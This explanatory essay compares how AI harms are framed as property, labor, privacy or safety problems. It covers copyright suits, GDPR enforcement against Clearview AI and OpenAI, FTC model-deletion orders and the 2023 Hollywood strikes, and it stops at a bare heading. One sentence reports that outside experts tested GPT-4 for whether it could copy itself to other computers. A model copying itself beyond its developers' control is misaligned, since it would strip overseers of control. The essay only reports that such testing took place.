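# Framing AI harms as property violations or as safety problems, and who benefits from each

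## Four ways to name a harm from AI, and the law that follows from each

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on large collections of text, images and sound, much of it the work of people who never agreed to that use. They offer these models to the public as chatbots, image generators and software that carries out tasks on its own. People have objected to these systems on at least four grounds. Authors and record labels call them theft of creative work. Unions see them as a threat to jobs and pay. Privacy regulators object to the use of personal data without a legal basis. A fourth group, ranging from parents to computer scientists, considers the systems dangerous.

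Each way of describing a harm from AI calls on different legal tools and benefits different people. A copyright suit and a safety statute may restrain the same company, but the suit ends in money for whoever owns the books, while the statute may give a regulator test results. This difference matters for catastrophic-risk governance, the rules and institutions meant to prevent mass-casualty or society-wide harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. People disagree about whether the campaigns over copyright, jobs and privacy have strengthened those rules or drawn attention and votes away from them.

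### What framing means

Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. In arguments about AI, a framing emphasizes one cause, one victim and one remedy. The property framing treats an AI harm as the use of something another person owns, such as a book or a voice. The labor framing treats it as a loss of jobs, pay or control over one's work. The privacy framing treats it as an unlawful use of personal data, and the safety framing treats it as danger to people from a system's behavior or misuse.

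Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one program as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same program, 22 percent chose it. Entman warns, however, that a frame a researcher finds in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own beliefs to it.

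Survey answers are only indirect evidence about legislation. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) offers more direct evidence from a deliberately mundane case, the forms that American federal agencies send to citizens and firms. From the 1930s to 1974, officials treated the forms as information the government needed and blamed complaints on citizens' failure to appreciate that need. The Bureau of the Budget approved nearly every request for a new form. After 1974, President Ford and a small group in Congress described the same paperwork as a burden that bureaucrats imposed on the public, and in 1980 Congress replaced the old statute with the Paperwork Reduction Act. The new definition also changed how success was measured. Ford told agencies to cut the number of their forms by 10 percent, and they often did so by stapling several short forms into one long one.

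Weiss concludes from this history that a definition that gains support legitimates some solutions, brings in some participants and devalues others, and determines which results people count. One case cannot show how often that happens, but the same pattern appears in how lawyers classify AI harms. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list six categories: disinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. They say they leave out copyright because they cover harm from using AI, while copyright disputes concern how companies make it. The choice is reasonable, but a legislator who relied only on their list would not hear novelists' complaints about copyright.

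A single act can also fall into more than one category. Suppose a company copies millions of books, social media posts and recordings from the internet without asking anyone, trains a chatbot on them and releases it to the public. What a lawyer can do about this depends on which category she puts it in.

### Three kinds of legal protection

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, supplied terms for comparing the options. They argue that whenever two people's interests conflict, as when a man likes noise and his neighbor likes silence, the state must decide who prevails. They call the winner's position an entitlement, and the state must then decide how to protect it.

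Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, another person may take or destroy the entitlement without consent if he pays the value that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under a rule of inalienability, the state forbids the transfer even when buyer and seller agree, as it does when someone offers to sell himself into slavery.

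Property rules can prevent a worthwhile sale when many owners have to agree to it. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The land is worth $8 million to the sellers and $10 million to the buyers, so a sale would benefit everyone. But it may never happen, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. If the town can force a sale at an official price, the park gets built, though an owner with a sentimental attachment to the land may get less than it was worth to her. AI developers make a similar argument when they tell regulators that nobody could negotiate licenses for all the works a leading model needs.

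The difficulty is greater with accidents. A driver cannot find every pedestrian he might hit and buy the right to injure them, so the law lets people drive and sets compensation for injuries afterward. A sale can also harm many people who have no part in it. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbors may be too numerous to organize and their losses too large for any buyer to cover. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed think banning the sale is the most efficient rule. Most entitlements combine the three kinds of protection, as do all the legal tools that people have applied to AI.

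### The chatbot as taken property

In the United States, only the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" under a copyright can sue for infringement, according to the statute reproduced in Stanford's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*. If a writer sold every right to her publisher for a flat fee, only the publisher can sue. This is why the word "rightsholder," which covers publishers and labels as well as creators, matters in later disputes.

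The claim arises once the copying has happened. A court may then order the infringer to stop copying, order infringing copies destroyed, and award money. Owners can prove their actual losses and the infringer's profits, or they can choose statutory damages, which are set per work and require no proof of loss. These ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. For 100,000 books, that is $75 million to $3 billion, or up to $15 billion for willful copying. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced potential damages calculated this way when it settled with book authors in 2025. Statutory damages are little help to the person who wrote the social media posts, since an owner can generally claim them only if the work was registered before the copying began.

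Copyright is formally a property rule, because owners can sell or license the right as they please. But a developer that copies first and pays later in effect turns it into a liability rule, with a court or a settlement setting the price.

The developer's main defense is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The developer has to prove it. Courts weigh four factors:

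- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was
- the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value

No formula combines the fair use factors. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office expected purpose and market effect to carry considerable weight in AI cases. It thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair use when the resulting model cannot reproduce portions of the works. It thought copying from pirate sites to generate competing material was unlikely to be fair use when licenses are reasonably available. Many uses fall between these examples, and the Office can only advise the judges who decide whether a use is fair.

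A 2019 EU directive requires member states to let anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material to find patterns. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving the right, for example in machine-readable form on a website, but not when research organizations or cultural heritage institutions mine for scientific research. An author who does nothing therefore loses control in the EU, while in the United States the same author keeps a claim that the developer must defeat. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that lawyers still dispute how far the exception covers generative AI.

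### The chatbot as a threat to work

A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot has almost no grounds to sue as a translator. No general rule in American or European law protects people from competition by machines. Workers do have collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract with an employer for a whole group of employees. US law requires the employer to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions but not to agree to anything, so much of the union's strength comes from the threat of a strike.

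A union contract can restrict the use of AI before anyone has lost a job. A screenwriters' union, for example, can bar studios from giving scripts to a chatbot, and an arbitrator can award back pay if a studio breaks the agreement. But the contract binds only the employers who sign it, and the company that trained the chatbot usually isn't one of them. Federal bargaining law also excludes independent contractors, including most illustrators and many translators.

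A single employee generally cannot waive what the collective contract guarantees, so for her the protection is close to inalienable, but her union can trade it for higher pay at the next negotiation. Curl and Rozenshtein considered broader statutes on automation unlikely in the near future, since many states had only recently set up advisory groups to study the question.

### The chatbot as misuse of personal data

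The posts in the training set contain names, illnesses, opinions and addresses. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires anyone who processes personal data to have at least one of six lawful bases: the person's consent; a contract with that person; a legal obligation; the protection of someone's life; a public task; or the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, provided that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. A company that scrapes the web cannot collect consent from millions of strangers, so it will normally argue that it has legitimate interests.

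Anyone whose data the company used may complain to a data protection authority or go to court, even if they never wrote anything of value. The company's duty begins when it collects the data, and an authority can order it to stop or fine it, or both. For breaches of the basic principles, including the conditions for consent, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*. The fine goes to the public purse. People who consent may later withdraw their consent, and they cannot sell the right to withdraw it.

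Curl and Rozenshtein point out that privacy may be easier for legislators to address than other AI risks because they have spent years building legal frameworks that they can adapt. But privacy law deals with personal information, and a chatbot trained without any could still help someone make a weapon.

### The chatbot as a danger

Safety has the least settled meaning of the four words. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights applied the word to harms from ordinary use of AI, including discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied it chiefly to mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other, and the two meanings lead to different law.

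Consumer and child safety can borrow from product-safety law. Someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker, often without having bought the product, and regulators can order dangerous goods off the market. This combines a liability rule with some inalienability, because the law in many places does not enforce clauses in which buyers waive the claim in advance. Calabresi and Melamed observe that banning such waivers favors buyers who get hurt over those who do not but still pay a higher price for the product.

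Lawsuits after the event are a poor answer to catastrophic risk. A company could not pay the damages for a pandemic, and because a much smaller sum would already bankrupt it, the threat of a larger one adds little deterrence. Legislators therefore turn to risk regulation, which requires companies to test, report and take precautions while the harm is still hypothetical. The duty applies even if no victim comes forward, and no individual can waive it. A user who accepts the terms of service does not consent for people outside the agreement, who are in the same position as a polluter's neighbors.

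The EU's AI Act, which European lawmakers negotiated between 2021 and 2024, applies this method to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many tasks. It adds duties for those with systemic risk, which is the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists all the grounds for a fine, including withholding documents from the Commission and failing to give it access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR. The Act also requires these providers to respect copyright opt-outs, so a penalty associated with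 safety also helps enforce the property claim.

### Regulatory capture

Any of these tools can end up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. Economists call this regulatory capture and associate the idea mainly with George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries commonly obtain regulation and have it designed for their benefit. A large firm may lobby for weak rules, or welcome strict ones if it can afford the lawyers and its smaller rivals cannot.

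Critics often say that safety rules favor large companies, and investors have said the same of copyright. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI start-ups, told the U.S. Copyright Office that treating training as infringement would benefit the largest technology companies, which have the most money. ASCAP, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, replied that licensing need not shut out small developers and that grants or public funding could help them. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and critic of unlicensed training, proposed sharing revenue with no payment up front. The Office acknowledged that licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets" and left the problem to antitrust law.

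Calabresi and Melamed caution that whatever reason a legislature gives for forbidding a bargain, some group gains from the ban, and that gain may or may not have been the motive. A big developer's gain from a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had shaped the text, through drafts, meetings or lobbying payments, and the public had got a worse rule as a result.

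### Five questions about catastrophic risk

A legal tool designed to protect authors may happen to slow a reckless developer, and a statute with "safety" in its title may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Five questions help to identify which harms a law addresses.

1. Does the tool bind a developer before release? Damages can deter in advance, but only a company that expects someone to catch it and that could afford the bill. A duty to test does not depend on either.
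2. Does it protect people who own nothing at issue? Most of those whom a catastrophe would harm have no copyright, contract or personal data in the dispute.
3. Can the developer pay and carry on unchanged? A license makes training lawful without making the model any safer. Compliance can be hollow as well, as the agencies with their staplers showed.
4. Does it give a public body information and staff? Lawsuits pry documents out of companies, but often under seal and for the other side's lawyers. A regulator needs the power to demand answers and also engineers who can understand them.
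5. Does its coalition last? Weiss found that a common description of a problem can hold allies together for a time, until circumstances change and the consensus unravels. Money is one such change. A publisher that has just signed a licensing deal with an AI company has less reason to turn up at the next hearing.

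## Privacy law reaches AI first, 2018 to 2026

Privacy regulators acted against AI companies before authors, unions or safety agencies did, mainly because they already had laws they could enforce. Illinois had regulated the commercial use of fingerprints and face scans since 2008, and the GDPR had applied since May 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could rely on a general ban on deceptive business practices from 1938.

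### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites and converted the faces into numerical templates. It sold police forces a search engine that matches a stranger's picture against those templates. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting face templates, and lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals in the United States. It also agreed to withhold the database from police in Illinois for five years, though police elsewhere could keep using it.

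Other people whose faces Clearview had collected brought class actions, which the company could not afford to settle in cash. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that instead gives the class a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, a share then worth about $52 million. The class can collect if Clearview lists its shares or finds a buyer, so people who objected to the business now have a financial interest in its success.

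In Europe, the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data on people in their countries. The French authority fined it a further €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it had complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the GDPR applied to it. Even large fines have little effect if the authorities can find no assets to seize.

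### Orders to delete a model

The FTC developed a remedy that a company cannot satisfy by paying money. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored users' photos. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them and they could not turn it off. The company also used millions of faces from users' photos to train software that it sold to other businesses.

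The order covered any model or algorithm that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. The company had 90 days to destroy them and then had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It risked civil penalties if it later broke the order. Because such an order includes the words "in part", a developer cannot save a model by showing that the unlawful data made up a small share of the training set. The remedy also suited an agency that usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice.

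The FTC had used a similar clause against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019. It later imposed deletion requirements on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a children's diet app in 2022, and on the doorbell maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. None of these companies developed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Deleting such a model could destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and engineers have no reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it. A court might well find a deletion order disproportionate. The order would also depend on where the data came from rather than what the model could do, so it could destroy a harmless model and leave a dangerous one alone.

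### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released the previous November, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of some subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond the leak. On March 30 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists four grounds:

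- OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no legal basis for training models on that data.
- ChatGPT produced false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained on personal data and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or requesting its erasure. Users could keep their conversations out of training, and new users had to enter their date of birth. OpenAI named legitimate interest as its lawful basis for training, one of two options the Garante had allowed. It offered a form to people who wanted a false statement corrected, and said it would research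 the problem further. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, ThePrint reported.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI on March 18, 2026, without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's privacy authority. Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had notified its charges and almost nine months before it decided the case. The judge held that the case should have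 moved to Ireland at that point. The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over infringements that had already ended, but the judge rejected this because an authority would then have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether it had the power to hear the case.

*Establish, Then Escape?* disputes the Roman court's reasoning. It argues that Ireland probably cannot punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, which would leave no authority able to do so. It also points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could use the same reasoning to defeat every pending fine by opening an office in one member state shortly before the decisions. The court's rule is easier to apply, but it lets a company influence which authority judges it.

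The annulled fine was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe for the launch of generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators achieved more by threatening to act. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X also agreed in 2024 to stop training its chatbot Grok on EU users' posts, after the Irish authority took it to court. Penalties since then have been small. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, partly over weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

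European users therefore gained some control over their data, but the Italian treasury received nothing. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass the block rose at the same time.

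### What the inquiries revealed about the models

The Garante first asked OpenAI about the leak, how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, and how it kept children out. OpenAI answered that it trained on material from the public internet, licensed collections, and text from users and paid trainers. It said it had excluded websites with large volumes of personal data. It also handed over its assessment of the data protection risks, which it first drafted in February 2023, almost three months after launching ChatGPT.

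None of these questions concerned whether the models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and the Garante had little reason under the GDPR to ask about this. Two weeks before the Italian order, OpenAI had voluntarily published the results of outside experts' tests of whether its new model, GPT-4, could assist with chemical weapons or copy itself to other computers. The privacy inquiry added nothing to those results, but it showed that a regulator could get a chatbot withdrawn from a national market within days, a power that no AI safety body in Europe or the United States had in 2023.

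### Privacy rules and large companies

Economists have studied whether the GDPR favors large firms in advertising, apps and venture capital, but not in AI. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration in the suppliers' market rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

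Other researchers found fewer new apps and less venture investment. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate of new releases. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. They found that, relative to American deals, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

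These figures should be discounted somewhat. The investment study covered only about four months under the new law, and if investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison counts it as both a European loss and an American gain. Losing an app that depended on selling its users' data is also different from losing a useful app. In his own 2022 review of the field, Johnson warns that researchers struggle to find a control group because the GDPR also affects firms outside Europe. He concludes that most studies document harm to firms and that benefits to consumers are harder to measure.

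How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Meta can train on its users' posts, while a start-up without users has to collect data from strangers or buy it. OpenAI could afford an Irish subsidiary and a contractor to check ages, but a company with five employees might leave Italy instead.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

In American courts, OpenAI itself invoked privacy against newspapers that were making a property claim. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for training on Times articles without permission. The Times and other newspapers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their work, and feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete theirs. At the newspapers' request, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users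 had asked it to erase.

OpenAI objected that the order broke the company's promises to users and conflicted with privacy law. Some users tried to join the case to protect their own conversations, but Wang denied their requests. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September.

The newspapers then sought the conversations themselves. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying more than 99.99 percent were unrelated to the case. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that conversations without newspaper text were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, and that a confidentiality order would protect users. Stein agreed in January 2026,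 noting that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI's concern for privacy coincided with its interest in disclosing less, but that does not invalidate the users' objection. They had no part in the dispute and could not opt out. The public also learned little, because the confidentiality order limited use of the logs to the lawsuit. A safety agency might have learned a good deal about misuse from the twenty million conversations.

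### Europe reconsiders

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission said the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The part that postpones duties under the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part is still under negotiation.

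The member states' governments announced their position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text adds an article to the GDPR that would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on this basis, as OpenAI has since 2023, but that lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article would settle the dispute in the developers' favor.

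The Council gave business only part of what it wanted. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data instead of adopting the narrower one the Commission had proposed. The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

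Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that privacy campaigners object to the AI article itself, which they call a blanket permission. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the campaign group noyb, warned of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). After the vote, noyb accused the governments of "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Both phrases come from the language of property, although the GDPR mostly gives people a right to know and to refuse, without setting a price on their data.

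The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, though its members were still deeply divided in October. It must then agree on a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until that text takes effect, the current GDPR still applies to companies that train AI on Europeans' data.

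## Creators turn to lawsuits and strikes, 2022 to 2023

In the United States, copyright owners and entertainment unions mounted the first large challenges to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They could act without new legislation because the Copyright Act dates from 1976 and the right to bargain collectively from the 1930s. Authors, publishers and actors also already had organizations with lawyers. The unions benefited from the timing of their contracts with the Hollywood studios. The screenwriters' contract expired on May 1, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the actors' contract expired soon afterward.

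Statutory damages made the lawsuits worth funding. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States "an outlier in the global copyright community" for letting owners choose such damages at any time before final judgment. They criticize many awards as arbitrary or excessive, since the statute gives judges little guidance beyond awarding what they consider just. But Sprigman (2024) found that the most common award was the minimum of $750 per work and that more than half came to less than $6,000, though nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000.

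The $750 minimum for a single photograph would hardly pay for a lawyer's first few hours, but across all the registered works in a large training set it adds up to a sum worth suing for. Lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds could therefore afford to bring class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

### The first lawsuits

Programmers sued first. On November 3, 2022, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed a class action against OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, where programmers share code. In *We’ve filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, Butterick (2022) described the proposed class as "possibly millions of GitHub users." The suit concerned Copilot, which suggests code to paying subscribers. Its developers had trained it on code from GitHub, much of which carries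 an open-source license. Such a license lets anyone reuse the code for free on certain conditions, usually including credit to the author.

A companion complaint a week later, *J. Doe 3 and J. Doe 4 v. GitHub, Inc* (2022), alleged that Copilot reproduced such code without the author's name, the copyright notice or the license terms. The programmers relied mainly on a 1998 statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing this information and sets damages of at least $2,500 per violation. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. Their lawyers assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received at least one unlawful output, counted three violations per output, and arrived at $9 billion. The programmers also wanted Copilot to supply the missing credits and added privacy claims over leaked personal data.

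The same lawyers sued the makers of three image generators in January 2023 on behalf of the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) described Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, as "a complex collage tool" that stored compressed copies of billions of pictures. This was a poor description because the model's file held roughly two bytes for each training image, far too little for a copy of every one, although researchers soon extracted near-copies of about a hundred.

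The artists' economic complaint was stronger. A customer who wanted a picture in Ortiz's style once had to pay Ortiz, but could now type her name into a generator. The artists sought damages for infringement and for the use of their names, and said they were suing "before their professions are eliminated." They were making a labor complaint through a property suit, and copyright was an awkward fit because it protects particular pictures, not a style.

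Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued Stability AI a few weeks later. In its amended complaint, *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2023), Getty alleged that Stability had copied more than 12 million photographs. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures bore a distorted version of Getty's watermark. Getty based its copyright claim on 7,216 photographs that it had registered. Statutory damages on those would come to between $5.4 million and $1.08 billion, and press reports had put Stability's value at $1 billion the previous October.

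In September 2023 the Authors Guild (2023) and 17 authors, including John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, sued OpenAI on behalf of fiction writers. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2023), said they wanted a "fair licensing regime" and statutory damages. The New York Times sued in December, after months of failed negotiations over payment. Its complaint, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2023), sought "billions of dollars" and said the Times owned more than 3 million registered works. If OpenAI had infringed all of them, the ordinary minimum for statutory damages would be $2.25 billion.

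Two of the corporate plaintiffs asked for more than money. Getty wanted the court to order Stability AI to destroy every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Getty Images Sues Stability AI Over Art Generator IP Violations*. The Times wanted the same for ChatGPT and other models trained on its articles, as DW's *ChatGPT* reported. These demands resembled the FTC's deletion orders, but private companies would control the threat and could drop it in exchange for a license. The Conversation's *Could a court really order the destruction of ChatGPT* explained that OpenAI could avoid such an order by proving that ChatGPT had lawful uses or that destroying it was unnecessary to prevent further infringement. OpenAI could also retrain its models without the Times's articles.

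### Objections to the lawsuits

The developers replied that training was fair use, and some people with no stake in the companies also opposed the suits. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley agreed with the developers that nobody could license a whole training set, so a victory for copyright owners would stop the training without getting the owners paid. Like Andreessen Horowitz, the journalist Timothy B. Lee feared that such a victory would favor the largest technology companies.

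Getty had an answer to Casey and Lemley, at least for photographs, because it had already licensed millions of images and other files for AI development. A company with one large catalog can do that easily, but it is much harder for a developer to find and pay the people who wrote millions of web pages. The novelists' proposed licensing regime would have helped only novelists.

Open-source programmers were divided over the lawsuit against GitHub Copilot. *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress*, a post on the blog Box of Cables, argued that a victory for the plaintiffs would do far more damage to free software than Copilot had. The plaintiffs thought Copilot was the threat because it took freely shared code and put it behind a paywall. Both sides wanted people to share code, but they disagreed about whether sharing depends more on credit or on freedom to reuse.

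### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, went on strike on May 2, 2023. Pay from streaming services was the larger issue, but the guild also wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, rejected the AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, and the strike ended on September 27, after 148 days.

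The WGA's summary of the contract lists four AI terms:

- AI "can't write or rewrite literary material," the contract's name for the writing that earns a writer pay and credit.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it.
- The company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild "reserves the right to assert" that training AI on writers' material breaches the contract or another law.

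According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first term prevents a studio from giving a writer a chatbot-generated screenplay and paying only for a rewrite. The studio has to treat her as the first writer, which protects her fee and her credit. The term does not stop the studio from generating a screenplay with a chatbot. John Rogers, a board member of the guild's western branch, saw this as a matter of principle as well as money. He said in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* that AI output was not creative work at all.

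The studios did not promise to keep scripts out of AI training sets, but the guild kept the right to argue that using scripts this way is not allowed.

### The actors' strike

SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, went on strike for 118 days beginning in July 2023. Its main concern about AI was the digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the union said the studios wanted to pay background actors half a day's wages to be scanned and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The studios denied this and said any use beyond the original film would need the actor's consent.

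The agreement, summarized in SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), generally requires a producer to get an actor's "clear and conspicuous" consent before making a replica of her. The producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of how the replica will be used, and must ask again before using it in another film unless the producer named that film when hiring her. If the replica appears in scenes she did not perform, the producer estimates how many days those scenes would have taken her and pays her for that time. An actor who earns $1,500 a day would get $4,500 for scenes that would have taken three days. Actors get nothing extra if they are stars on large flat fees or if their existing pay would have covered the work.

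Background actors got a further protection. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* says producers cannot use replicas to fill the background jobs that the contract reserves for union members.

The contract gives actors less protection against synthetic performers, its term for invented people who resemble no identifiable actor. A producer that uses one in place of a human has to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any." If the producer breaks this rule, an arbitrator can award money but cannot stop the film. An individual actor has a veto only if the producer names her in an instruction to the AI and copies a recognizable feature, such as her nose. The two sides left payment for AI training to later meetings.

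Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and the union's AI adviser, objected most to synthetic performers. TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions* reported that she said members should approve the deal only "if they don't want to work anymore." In Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members*, she likened the union's acceptance of generative AI to letting studios hire non-union actors.

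Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board, attacked the consent rules. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). "It's coercion." An actor who refused a replica might lose the part. The rule on other films partly meets this objection, because the actor has usually finished the first job by the time the producer asks. But the objection still applies to the film she is being hired for, because the producer can put the consent clause in her employment contract.

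The union's president, Fran Drescher, answered that the union needed some language in the contract to build on. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI, and that continuing the strike would not have increased the union's leverage. A member of the negotiating committee gave an actor a less confident explanation, The New Republic reported, saying, "We didn't feel like you guys could hold out any longer." In December, 78 percent of those who voted approved the contract.

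### Owners and workers

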